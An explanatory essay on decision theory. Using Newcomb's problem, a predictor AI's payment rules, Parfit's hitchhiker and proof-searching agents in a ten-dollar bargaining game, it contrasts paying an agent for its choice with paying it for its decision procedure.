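# Whether an AI's payment should depend on how an agent decides or on what the agent would do

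## The payment case and three rules for paying

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, where an agent is anything that picks among options to pursue a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In most of its problems, the agent acts and the consequences follow. A smaller group of problems adds a predictor, a person or machine that works out what the agent will choose and acts on that prediction beforehand. If the predictor hands out money, the amount can depend on what the agent does, what it would do, or how it decides. These three rules are easy to confuse, but different agents earn the most under each.

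### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the oldest problem in this family, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual version. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this.

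There is a simple argument for each answer. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. The agent gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. But people who take only the opaque box nearly always get $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always get $1,000. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

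The arguments conflict even if the predictor is barely better than guessing. If it is right with probability R, a one-boxer gets R × $1,000,000 on average and a two-boxer gets $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. At 90% accuracy, that is $900,000 against $101,000. One-boxers get more on average whenever R is above 0.5005.

Each argument has a theory behind it. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the world, which is taking one box. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. That includes the contents of the opaque box, so it takes both boxes. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third theory, FDT. An FDT agent regards its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output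 that would turn out best, counting everything that depends on that output. A competent forecast of the agent depends on it, so the FDT agent also takes one box. All three theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility, but they differ over how it should imagine the world in which it chooses otherwise.

### The payment case

Without its boxes, Newcomb's problem is a question about payment. In this illustration, an agent may take or leave $1,000 on a table. The payer, an AI that can read or predict the agent, gives the agent either $1,000,000 or nothing.

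Gallow describes a similar case in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*. An evil genius gives you an envelope containing a cheque and asks whether you will pay her £1,000. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if a brain scan years ago led her to predict that you would pay, and for £1,000 if not. Her predictions are right about 60% of the time.

Assume that the payer's predictions are never wrong and that the agent is a deterministic program, which always gives the same answer to the same input. These assumptions are much more realistic for software than for people. Neal doubts that anyone could measure and simulate a human brain well enough to predict every chooser. But if an AI runs on an ordinary digital computer in an artificial environment, a predictor could run a duplicate first on a faster machine and see what it chooses. Neal sets that case aside because Newcomb's problem is about how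 humans should decide. This section uses it because it makes the calculations exact.

A payment rule is a function that takes facts about the agent and returns the amount that the payer hands over.

Under rule A, the payer watches the agent and pays the million as an ordinary reward after the agent has left the $1,000 on the table.

Rule B is Newcomb's problem. The payer works out what the agent would do and pays in advance, giving $1,000,000 if the agent would leave the money and nothing if the agent would take it. By the time the agent reaches the table, the payer has either deposited the million in its account or not, and the agent cannot check until it has chosen.

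Under rule C, the payer pays only agents that run one named procedure, here picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Such an agent leaves the money because "leave" comes before "take", but an agent that leaves it for any other reason gets nothing. The rule adapts the Alphabetical Box, a puzzle from Yudkowsky (2010), *Timeless Decision Theory*, in which a box contains a million dollars if and only if the predictor believes that the agent will choose by alphabetising. Arbital's *Fair problem class* contrasts paying $10 for choosing X with paying $10 for choosing X only if the agent chose it because X comes first in the alphabet.

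Rules B and C look alike because both allow the payer to examine the agent ahead of time. To tell them apart, it helps to distinguish an agent's choice from its decision procedure, which is the algorithm it uses to arrive at that choice. For example, an agent that weighs costs and an agent that consults the alphabet may both leave the money, making the same choice by different procedures. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) formalizes this distinction in a model with one variable for the agent's act and another for the decision theory the agent follows.

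A counterfactual action is what an agent would do in some situation, whether or not the situation arises. A policy lists one such action for each situation the agent might observe. At the table the agent learns nothing about the payment before it chooses, so its policy is a single action. If the payer instead posted a notice announcing whether it had paid, there would be two possible notices and therefore four policies: always leave the money, always take it, leave it only if the notice announces payment, or take it only if the notice announces payment.

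Under rule B, the payer bases payment on a counterfactual action that the agent later gets to perform. Under rule C, the payer bases it on the agent's decision procedure. In Yudkowsky's terms, the problem is action-determined under rule A (only acts already performed count) and decision-determined under rule B (what the agent would choose also counts). Under rule C it is neither.

### Four agents under the three rules

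Four agents come to the table. The first, which Yudkowsky constructed and named Gloria, works out how much the choosers of each option end up with and picks the option whose choosers get the most. The second follows CDT. The third, the alphabetiser, picks the alphabetically first option without looking at the consequences. The fourth is a program that always takes the money. Every agent that can use the information knows which rule is in force, and none has a chance to rewrite itself beforehand. The sums include the $1,000 where the agent takes it.

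| Agent | Rule A: payment after the agent leaves the money | Rule B: payment in advance if the agent would leave it | Rule C: payment only to alphabetisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloria (picks the best-paid choice) | leaves, $1,000,000 | leaves, $1,000,000 | takes, $1,000 |
| CDT agent | leaves, $1,000,000 | takes, $1,000 | takes, $1,000 |
| Alphabetiser | leaves, $1,000,000 | leaves, $1,000,000 | leaves, $1,000,000 |
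| Program that always takes | takes, $1,000 | takes, $1,000 | takes, $1,000 |

The column for rule A is uncontroversial because leaving the money brings about the larger payment. Gloria sees that leavers end up with $1,000,000 and takers with $1,000, and the CDT agent sees that leaving has the better effect. The alphabetiser also leaves the money, but only because of how the options happen to be spelled. Yudkowsky recounts a variant by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the predictor may watch the choice before filling the box. He notes that any decision theorist would leave the $1,000 if they knew the predictor would watch first.

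Under rule B nothing changes for Gloria, since agents who leave the $1,000 still end up with $1,000,000 and those who take it end up with $1,000. The CDT agent switches to taking the $1,000. It reasons that the million is already in the account or already absent, and that taking the $1,000 can't change this and is a gain in both cases. The payer foresaw this and paid nothing, so the CDT agent ends up with $1,000, the same as the program that always takes the money without any reasoning. The alphabetiser leaves the $1,000 and gets the million, because under rule B the payer ignores an agent's reasons.

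Causal decision theorists mostly accept the $1,000 figure but deny that it counts against the agent. They reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. The figure also depends on timing, since it applies to an agent that first considers the matter after the payer has acted. A CDT agent that heard about the arrangement before the payer examined it, and that could bind itself, would commit to leaving the money, because the commitment would then cause the payment. Yudkowsky emphasizes this point.

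Rule C pays the alphabetiser the million for being an alphabetiser, as relabelling the options shows. If they were called "accept" and "decline", the alphabetiser would accept the $1,000. Its total would fall to $1,000 under rules A and B but rise to $1,001,000 under rule C.

The other agents can't get the million under rule C whatever they choose, so their choice affects only the $1,000. The CDT agent takes it, and so does the program that always takes. Gloria's choice is less clear, because Yudkowsky defines that agent only for problems in which the outcome depends on choices alone, which is not true under rule C. If Gloria applied its method naively, it would see that only leavers get the million and would leave the $1,000 too, but for the wrong reason, and so get nothing. The entry in the table assumes that Gloria compares only agents with its own procedure, among whom takers get $1,000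 and leavers get $0. That fits what Yudkowsky writes about a predictor who pays by type of agent and ignores the decision, which is that everyone takes both boxes because there is no particular reason to leave the thousand behind. An EDT agent (on the standard reading of the theory) and an FDT agent, each certain of its own procedure, would have the same row as Gloria.

### Rule B as a program

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, wrote Newcomb's problem as a few lines of code. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT in which the agent chooses the policy that looked best before it observed anything.) The world is a program, and the agent is a subroutine that the world calls. Adapted to the table and the payer, it runs like this:

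```
def world():
    # First call: the payer fixes the payment.
    payment = 1000000 if agent() == "leave" else 0
    # Second call: the agent acts.
    from_table = 1000 if agent() == "take" else 0
    return payment + from_table
```

In Yudkowsky's account, the predictor fills the box at 7AM according to the sort of choice the agent makes, and the agent makes that choice at 8AM. Because the agent is deterministic and both calls give it the same input, both calls return the same word. If the word is "leave", the world returns 1,000,000 + 0. If it is "take", the world returns 0 + 1,000. The other two entries in Newcomb's payoff table, $1,001,000 and $0, would require the calls to return different words. The CDT agent reasons about them anyway. It holds the result of the first call fixed and varies the second, so it arrives at a sum that the program cannot return.

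Rule A needs only one call to the agent. The world stores the agent's answer and then pays based on it. Rules A and B use the same function from choice to money, $1,000,000 for leaving and $1,000 for taking, and swapping one for the other changes the payment only in the CDT agent's row. Rule C doesn't fit this form. The payer would have to inspect the agent's source code, because a call returns only "leave" or "take" and doesn't reveal how the agent decided.

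Writing the prediction as a call raises a difficulty for the CDT agent's $1,000. A commenter on Slepnev's post observed that one call stands for the agent's actual thinking and the other for a perfect prediction of it. If the payer predicts by running the agent, the agent thinks the matter through twice and may be unable to tell which run it is in. Neal works through the human version, with a conscious simulation, and finds that CDT can then favour leaving the thousand. Leaving it causes a payment of $1,000,000 if the agent is in the payer's run and loses $1,000 if it is at the real table, so at even odds the expected gain from leaving is half the difference, $499,500. This holds only if the simulated agent cares what the real one receives. If it doesn't, it should choose as though it were at the real table and take the thousand. The $1,000 entry therefore assumes a CDT agent that is sure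 it is at the real table, perhaps because the payer analyses its code without running it.

The program also doesn't allow for coin tosses, but Nozick's original problem did. He stipulated that if the predictor foresees a randomised choice, it leaves the opaque box empty. As Yudkowsky points out, an agent that takes one box on a coin flip then does worse than an agent that takes one box after reasoning about it, so Newcomb's problem included a little of rule C from the start. Neal finds the stipulation unmotivated and compares it to emptying the box for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms.

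## Why paying for choices differs from paying for procedures

When one agent earns less than another, it may have decided badly, or the payer may have been biased against agents of its kind. Yudkowsky needed to tell these cases apart because he wanted to use poor earnings as evidence against a decision theory. He began by calling a decision procedure reflectively inconsistent if an agent that uses it wishes it used a different one. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem has this wish, since it would get the million if it were an agent that takes one box.

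Regret is too broad a test of whether an agent reasons badly. In a harsher version of the Alphabetical Box, box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000, and a superintelligence will kill the agent's three-year-old daughter unless the agent picks a box by alphabetical order. The superintelligence monitors thoughts, so picking box A to save her doesn't count. An AI with access to its own source code would edit it to choose alphabetically for that one hour. Any agent that cared about the daughter would want to make this edit, and wanting it doesn't show that the agent reasoned badly before. Yudkowsky therefore had to say which problems are suitable for comparing agents by their earnings.

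### The three problem classes

Yudkowsky calls a problem algorithm-invariant if a given choice leads to the same outcome whatever algorithm produced it. Decision theorists assume this whenever they draw a payoff table whose rows are choices. Yudkowsky imagines the outrage if a theorist defended "Q-theory" with a table whose rows were theories, in which Q-theorists get $1,000,000 and causal decision theorists get $1,000.

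He separates the other two classes by what facts about the agent the problem's mechanism may use. The mechanism is the step-by-step computation of what each agent ends up with. In an action-determined problem, it may use only the acts the agent has already performed. In a decision-determined problem, it may also use the sort of choice the agent makes in any decision it faces, including later ones. Both kinds of problem are algorithm-invariant, since neither kind of mechanism may use the agent's algorithm.

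Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined. Under rule A, the payer sees the agent leave the $1,000 and then pays. The payments would be the same if we replaced the condition "the agent left the money" with "the agent is the sort that leaves the money here". The converse is false, because under rule B the payer decides whether to pay before the agent acts.

Some payments depend on a choice rather than a procedure and still fall outside the decision-determined class. The agent at the table makes one choice under either rule, and that choice determines the total. A payment in the class can't depend on what the agent would choose in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This payment falls outside the class if the agent never faces Newcomb's problem.

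No agent can systematically beat a CDT agent on action-determined problems or Gloria on decision-determined ones. Yudkowsky explains why with the example of Randy, an agent who can press one of two buttons. The brown button pays $1,000 and the orange one pays $10,000, but pressing orange also cancels a deposit of $1,000,000 due on Wednesday. If Randy leaves the deposit out of his reasoning, he presses orange and gets $10,000 instead of $1,001,000. An agent does best when its reasoning includes everything that depends on its choice. A CDT agent's reasoning does so as long as only its acts have consequences. Under rule B, the payer's forecast also depends on the agent's choice, and in Yudkowsky's view the CDT agent repeats Randy's mistake by leaving the forecast out.

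### Why the record of payments is not enough

One could try to classify a problem by looking at what past agents received. If everyone who made the same choice got the same amount, the payer would seem to be paying for choices. Yudkowsky gives a counterexample with two vaccines, A and B, that make people ill for a day, a week or a month. Nearly everyone has taken A, and all of them were ill for a week. A few people have taken B, and all of them were ill for a month. That record fits a simple rule from choice to outcome, but the real rule also involves a person's genotype:

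| Genotype | Takes vaccine A | Takes vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| GA | ill for a week | ill for a month |
| GB | ill for a week | ill for a day |

By coincidence, everyone who has tried vaccine B had genotype GA. Until people know this, avoiding B isn't foolish. Once they know the facts and their own genotypes, those with GB should take B. Someone with GB who takes A anyway chooses foolishly, even though a sensible person with GA makes the same choice and has the same week of illness. Whether a choice was good depends on what the other choice would have brought, which a record of outcomes doesn't show. Yudkowsky therefore looks at the mechanism and requires that it depend on nothing about the agent except the agent's choice.

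This requirement is looser than equal payment in one respect. Suppose the payer gives the million with 90% probability to agents that would leave the $1,000. Two agents that make the same choice may then receive different amounts, but only by chance, so the problem is still decision-determined.

The record can also make a harmless choice look dangerous. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who don't. This is because a gene that makes people prone to abscesses also makes them fond of gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers die. Chewing lowers the risk in both groups, even though chewers as a whole die far more often.

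Many predictors that do better than chance would work more like this gene than like the payer under rule B. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a predictor that goes by nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. An English agent who takes one box therefore finds it empty. The payment depends on nationality, so the problem is not decision-determined, however often the predictor is right.

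Neal discusses a game-show story in which the predictor is right 99% of the time but asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Neal changes the story so that contestants can't infer this. He also builds realistic versions of Newcomb's problem in which predictors sort people into categories, and concludes that taking both boxes is rational in these versions too.

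Yudkowsky's argument from earnings doesn't apply to such cases, because it requires a payer who would make a different forecast for an agent with the same background who chose differently. In a related objection to FDT, MacAskill argues that if the predictor isn't running or representing the agent's algorithm, an FDT agent would treat the forecast as merely correlated with its choice and take both boxes, even though FDT's defenders use the appeal of taking one box to motivate the theory.

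### Swapping the procedure

A payer can read an agent's source code from the first line to the last and still pay only for the choice. Here are two payers that do read it:

```
def pay_for_choice(source):
    forecast = work_out_choice(source)
    return 1000000 if forecast == "leave" else 0

def pay_for_procedure(source):
    return 1000000 if picks_by_alphabet(source) else 0
```

The first payer may learn a great deal about the agent, but the payment depends only on whether the agent would choose "leave" or "take". Two programs that make the same choice get the same amount, however differently they work. The second payer never asks what the agent would choose. A payer could even pay for procedures without reading code, by asking agents which decision theory they follow and paying according to the answer.

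We can therefore test a payment rule by replacing the agent's decision procedure with another that leads to the same choice and seeing whether the amount changes. If we replace the alphabetiser from the payment case with a program whose only instruction is to leave the money, the payer still gives a million under rule B, but under rule C the payment drops from a million to nothing.

If the amount changes even once, the payer is paying at least partly for the procedure. One match proves much less, as with the vaccine record, because the two agents may get the same amount under a rule that would pay other agents differently. The test also covers only procedures. If every swap leaves the amount unchanged, the problem is algorithm-invariant, but the amount could still depend on the agent's genotype or nationality. Showing that a problem is decision-determined would require swapping everything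 about the agent except its choice.

With an imperfect predictor, we have to compare the probability of each forecast. Sjölander lets an agent's decision theory influence the forecast through eye movements, body language and neural activity, so two theories might leave different traces even if they lead to the same act. He raises the possibility that CDT agents are harder to read than followers of a theory of his own, although both would take both boxes. To keep the comparison simple, he assumes that if two theories lead every agent to the same act, each forecast is as likely under one theory as under the other. This assumption restates the swap test in terms of probabilities. For a real predictor, it would be a factual claim that needs checking.

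Nozick's original predictor fails the test because it penalises agents who decide by tossing a coin, as he specifies in a footnote. Suppose one agent reasons its way to leaving the $1,000, and another leaves it because of a coin toss. They make the same choice, but the first gets $1 million and the second gets nothing. With a fair coin, the second agent averages $500, since it gets the $1,000 half the time and nothing otherwise.

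Yudkowsky repairs the problem by assuming either that the agent has no coin or that the predictor can forecast the toss. In the second case, the coin-flipper gets $1,000,000 or $1,000 depending on the toss, an average of $500,500. Neal mentions another repair, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which a predictor who foresees that the agent will take one box with probability p fills the box with probability p. The agent's average is then p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is again $500,500 for a fair coin. An EDT agent sets p to 1 and a CDT agent sets it to 0, so they still disagree.

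Aaronson's version also shows that the test depends on what counts as a choice. If the agent chooses p and the coin only carries out that choice, then Nozick's predictor treats everyone who picks p = ½ alike and passes the test after all. Yudkowsky avoids this by counting only the act the agent finally performs, not any earlier resolution. He recalls a rabbi who got round a red light by driving through a petrol station, and who thought this acceptable so long as he had meant to buy petrol when he turned in. Yudkowsky assumes that such manoeuvres don't fool the predictor.

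Randomising can also be hard to distinguish from thinking. Neal describes someone who takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The result is effectively random to that person until they add up the digits, but a predictor that simulates their thoughts could forecast it. A payer that follows Nozick's footnote would have to decide whether this person has randomised.

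### The charge that the payer rewards irrationality

Causal decision theorists can accept these distinctions and still deny that the CDT agent did anything wrong. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" by saying that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis argues in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about having a million, because there was no million to be had by the time they chose. He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the irrational act doesn't cause the payment.

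James Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT, turned this into a conversation, which Yudkowsky quotes. A psychologist has put $1,000,000 into the account of anyone likely to refuse an offer of $1,000. Irene refused and is rich, while Rachel accepted and is not. Rachel explains that she is the type who takes the money and the psychologist knew it, so $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel admits she does, but says she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing Irene's choice.

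Rachel could have had $1,000 or nothing, and she took the $1,000. Irene could have had $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and she took the $1,000,000. On Joyce's view, Irene had better options than Rachel but chose badly among them.

Yudkowsky replies that Rachel would be happy to be any agent that refuses the money, whatever its reason. She doesn't need Irene's genes or way of thinking. A gum chewer with the abscess gene wishes for a different gene, which no decision about gum could give her. This is a good argument that the psychologist pays for the choice, but Rachel never denied that. She holds that by the time she chooses, the psychologist's opinion of her is as fixed as a gene would be, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't address that claim.

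Lewis asked whether one-boxers must at least agree that a good predictor could make irrational people rich. He concluded that they need not, and gave a proof. Suppose a payer announces that it will provide the million for whoever makes the choice that EDT counts as irrational. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is there given that it leaves the $1,000, and let q be the probability given that it takes the $1,000. For an EDT agent, leaving the $1,000 is better if p is greater than q + 0.001, because $1,000 is a thousandth of a million.

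- If p is more than q + 0.001, taking is the irrational choice. The payer therefore rewards taking, which makes p close to 0 and q close to 1. That contradicts the assumption.
- If p is less than q + 0.001, leaving is the irrational choice. The payer rewards leaving, so p is close to 1 and q is close to 0, another contradiction.
- If p equals q + 0.001, neither choice is irrational and the payer never pays. Both probabilities are then close to 0, and taking is better by about $1,000, so the two choices aren't tied.

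By the standard of evidential decision theory, a payer cannot credibly promise a large reward for an irrational choice, because the promise makes that choice rational. Two-boxers can consistently say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, while one-boxers can consistently say that no predictor could do so except by surprise. Lewis, a two-boxer himself, called this a standoff.

His proof applies only to payments for choices. A payer could give a million to everyone except agents who follow EDT, regardless of what anyone chooses. An EDT agent would miss out on the million without having made a mistake by its own standard. So an evidential decision theorist has a principled reason to treat payments for choices differently from payments for procedures.

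Yudkowsky also describes a broader objection to paying for dispositions. According to this objection, the purpose of making decisions is to find the act with the best effects, much as the purpose of belief is to represent the world correctly. If a payer gave a million dollars to everyone who believes that the sky is green, the believers would get rich, but no one would conclude that they were good at forming beliefs. On the same view, rewarding a disposition to leave $1,000 on a table attaches an effect to decision-making that has nothing to do with its purpose.

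### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. The man has no money with him, so he promises the stranger a reward once he is home. He cannot lie convincingly, and he knows that he never does what will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. The stranger can see this and leaves him there.

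Yudkowsky supposes that the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol and that the reward is $100. An entirely selfish driver makes $80 by rescuing someone who will pay and loses $20 by rescuing someone who won't. If the driver thinks the traveller will pay with probability r, a rescue is worth $100r − $20 on average, so the driver should stop whenever r is above 20%. The driver doesn't have to care about rationality or even honesty. Yudkowsky compares the travellers to black boxes, some of which produce $100 when carried out of the desert, while the rest produce nothing.

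The hitchhiking case is an effective reply to the charge that Newcomb's problem is artificial. Newcomb's predictor gives away a million dollars for no apparent reason, but the driver is trying to make $80, and people who can partly read one another will often have similar reasons to act on what they expect each other to do. The driver's offer also depends on whether the traveller would pay, not on how the traveller decides, so someone who would pay out of gratitude gets the same lift as someone who would pay out of habit.

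But a payment can arise naturally and still be an unfair test of decision-making. People often reward and punish one another for their beliefs and ways of thinking. In a forum exchange, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, one writer points out that people who adopt FDT will face a real penalty, because academic philosophers will think them silly. Another replies that someone could attach a penalty like that to any theory, which is why such problems count as unfair. That seems right, but then the sky-colour objection needs a further answer. The hitchhiker case supplies one only because the driver cares about the payment itself, which the traveller will choose whether to make.

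The case is a difficulty for CDT only when the driver can read the traveller directly and no one will hear what happened afterwards. If the driver relies on the traveller's reputation, a CDT agent may well pay, because paying now causes people to trust it later. Yudkowsky grants this and makes the same point about repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent will leave $1,000 behind in the first round if doing so raises the expected value of later rounds by more than $1,000. With one later round, the chance of getting $1 million would have to rise by just over 0.1 percentage points.

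In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests another way out, changing what the agent wants. In his examples, an agent that follows CDT will refuse a blackmailer if it is proud enough, and will cooperate with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma if it cares about the twin. Similarly, a traveller who hated breaking promises would pay the driver and would therefore get the lift. This works for people, who often have such feelings, but it gives no advice to a traveller who cares only about money and survival.

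The case gives no direct support to EDT either. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version with a $1,000 reward and a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy. An EDT agent that has reached the city already knows it is safe, so paying would only be bad news, and it refuses, as a CDT agent does. Only the FDT agent pays. In his original passage, Parfit claims only that it would have been better for the traveller to be trustworthy. Rachel could agree and still say that once he is home, he has no reason to hand over $100.

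### Whether "fair" is a neutral standard

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They concede that no decision theory does best on every problem, because a payer could punish followers of a particular theory or punish an agent for behaving rationally in some other problem. They hope for a theory that does at least as well as its rivals on every fair problem. They say that FDT looks promising and that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem on which it loses, although they acknowledge that fairness still lacks a formal definition.

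Yudkowsky's earlier paper instead calls a problem fair if he would count an agent's poor performance on it against that agent's rationality. Anyone who calls Newcomb's problem fair in that sense is already saying that the CDT agent is at fault. The later definition avoids this. Joyce and Soares could examine the payer's mechanism and agree that it depends only on what the agent would choose. They would still disagree about whether earning less under it is a failure of rationality, which the definition does not settle.

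A causal decision theorist could also propose a different standard and count only action-determined problems as fair. Yudkowsky admits that there is "a scent of justice" in judging agents only by what they have done. CDT never loses by this standard, just as Gloria never loses by the decision-determined one. Yudkowsky defends the wider class of decision-determined problems on the grounds that Gloria chooses as a CDT agent does on action-determined problems and earns at least as much on the others. This argument is persuasive if the aim is to pick the kind of agent that will earn the most, but it has no force against someone who thinks that an agent already facing a choice should treat its options as given.

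The dispute is then about which agents to compare. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents it as a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Erica says that riches are evidence of rationality if people face the same choice repeatedly and always choose the same way. Chloe objects that this compares people who had different opportunities. Their disagreement repeats the two original arguments about the boxes, and the arithmetic in both is correct. Adam Bales's *Richness and rationality* also argues that the argument from earnings leaves the debate over CDT unresolved.

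MacAskill traces part of the trouble to the phrase "utility achieved", which can apply to acts or to agents. An act can be the best one available to an agent even though a different kind of agent would have had better options. Schwarz similarly distinguishes someone who has to choose now from an engineer who wants to build an agent that will do well over its lifetime. He agrees that the engineer should consider how others will treat the agent because of its dispositions. But he rejects FDT's advice to the chooser, and says that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

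Sjölander asks a version of the engineer's question, and his answer depends on the predictor. He imagines a policy-maker who can make a whole population follow one decision theory and wants the highest average earnings. Suppose the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to forecast two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. With the usual sums, CDT earns more if Δ is below 0.001, and EDT earns more if Δ is above it. If the predictor bases its forecasts only on age and education, which a new decision theory wouldn't change, Δ is 0 and the policy-maker should promote CDT. If the theory completely determines the forecast, Δ is 1, and EDT agents average $1,000,000 while CDT agents average $1,000.

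So the standard of fairness is a neutral description of what the payer pays for, and it suits the engineer or the policy-maker, who choose before the payer does. But it favours one-boxers when used to test what an agent facing the boxes should do, because it counts a payment the agent can no longer cause as part of what the agent's choice earned. Even the engineer can't rely on this standard alone. Schwarz notes that if someone is set on punishing FDT agents, a wise engineer won't build one, even though the punishment is unfair.

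## How an exact amount follows from an algorithm and not from a fixed plan

Under the payment rules so far, someone set the sums beforehand and the payer only had to check whether the agent qualified. An AI may also have to work out a sum itself. Suppose it has to split $10 with another program and asks for exactly $5. An observer sees the same request whether its programmers typed the number 5 into the code or wrote a method for finding the best amount to ask for.

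An AI with a fixed plan asks for the same amount whoever its opponent is, while an AI that uses an algorithm calculates the amount from a description of the situation, so a different description can lead to a different amount. If the AI asks for $5 because of its algorithm, then 5 is the result of the calculation for this opponent and these rules.

### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes an agent that calculates its choices in this way. The setting is the same as in the program for Newcomb's problem given earlier, except that the agent can also read the source code of the world and of itself. The agent's author doesn't know which world it will face, so the method has to work for many different ones. It has three steps:

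1. The agent goes through every proof up to some maximum length, using standard axioms of arithmetic.
2. It keeps the proofs of statements with the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U", where A is an action and U is a payoff.
3. When the search is over, it finds the statement with the highest U and returns the A that goes with it.

In Newcomb's problem, let 1 stand for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both. If we replace each call to the agent in the world's code with 2, the total is $1,000, and if we replace it with 1, the total is $1,000,000. Both results have short proofs, which the agent can find without analysing its own code, so it returns 1 and gets $1,000,000.

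An "if-then" statement with a false premise is true whatever comes after the "then". The agent never returns 2, so its statement about returning 2 is true, but so is the statement that if the agent returns 2, the world returns a billion dollars. This does no harm because the agent acts only on statements it can prove, and it can't prove that one. If it could, it would return 2 to get the billion, which would make the premise true. The world would then have to return a billion dollars although its code gives $1,000, so arithmetic would be inconsistent.

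A commenter on the post used similar reasoning to argue that the agent can prove only one payoff for each action. Two different payoffs for returning 2 would amount to a contradiction, and any payoff at all follows from a contradiction, including one large enough to make the agent return 2. The agent can't use this argument itself, because the argument assumes that the axioms are consistent, and the axioms aren't strong enough to prove that. (Misleading proofs can still trip up some agents of this kind.)

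The search always ends because the agent stops at the maximum proof length and never runs the world's code, which might contain a copy of the agent. Slepnev suggests that if the agent finds no suitable proof, it could return zero or act at random.

Another commenter asked why the agent needs proofs when it could replace each call to itself with a 1, run the world, do the same with a 2, and keep whichever number led to more money. Slepnev conceded that proofs add little to this method, except when the world calls a second program that is written differently but provably returns the same value as the agent. This exception matters for predictors because a payer's model of an agent will seldom be an exact copy of its code. An agent that replaced only the calls to itself would treat the payer's forecast as fixed, as a CDT agent does. The proof-searching agent can find the connection between the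 forecast and its own choice.

The method is optimal only if the world depends on nothing about the agent except the value it returns, as under rules A and B. One commenter compared such a world to someone who reads a number the agent has written on paper and doesn't analyse the handwriting.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) run the search in a different order. Their agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. They put no limit on the length of the proofs, so no computer could run this version. They offer it as a definition of the best policy, not as something to build.

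### Dividing ten dollars

In the discussion of his post, Slepnev proposed a bargaining game. Two programs read each other's source code, and each names a whole number of dollars. Each program gets the amount it named if the two numbers add up to 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing.

Suppose first that a proof-searching agent plays against an exact copy of itself. The two run the same code on the same input, so if one names n, the other does too, and the agent can prove this. Each then gets n dollars as long as 2n is at most 10. Naming 4 leads to $4, naming 5 leads to $5, and naming 6 leads to nothing, so the agent names 5. The number 5 isn't in its code, and the same program would name 6 if there were $12 to divide.

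If the opponent is a program whose only instruction is "return 9", it names 9 whatever the agent does. Any number above 1 from the agent would take the total past 10, so the agent names 1 and gets $1, while the program gets $9.

| Program | Against its own copy | Against "return 9" | Against "return 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes its answer | names 5, gets $5 | names 1, gets $1 | names 7, gets $7 |
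| "return 5" | names 5, gets $5 | names 5, gets nothing | names 5, gets $5 |
| "return 9" | names 9, gets nothing | names 9, gets nothing | names 9, gets nothing |

If the computing program plays against "return 5", both output 5 and both get $5. Someone who saw only that game couldn't tell which program had calculated its number. They would have to see each program play a different opponent.

A programmer could also copy the top row into a lookup table and get a program that gives the same three replies. But an opponent might submit any of infinitely many programs, and the table would have no entry for one the programmer hadn't thought of.

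The argument for $5 relies on the two sides being copies. Slepnev warns that it no longer helps such agents if the game's payoffs are even slightly asymmetric. The agent can't assume that both sides will do the same thing, so it has to prove what its opponent will do, while the opponent may be trying to prove what the agent will do. An agent can rarely prove what it will do itself, because it would have to show that its search won't find a proof of a higher payoff. Slepnev also points out that a maximising program that could handle every game would yield a single correct solution to every bargaining problem, and he thinks it very unlikely that one exists. The argument shows that two copies ask for $5 in a symmetric game, but it doesn't provide a general theory of fair division.

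### Whether $1 is the right answer

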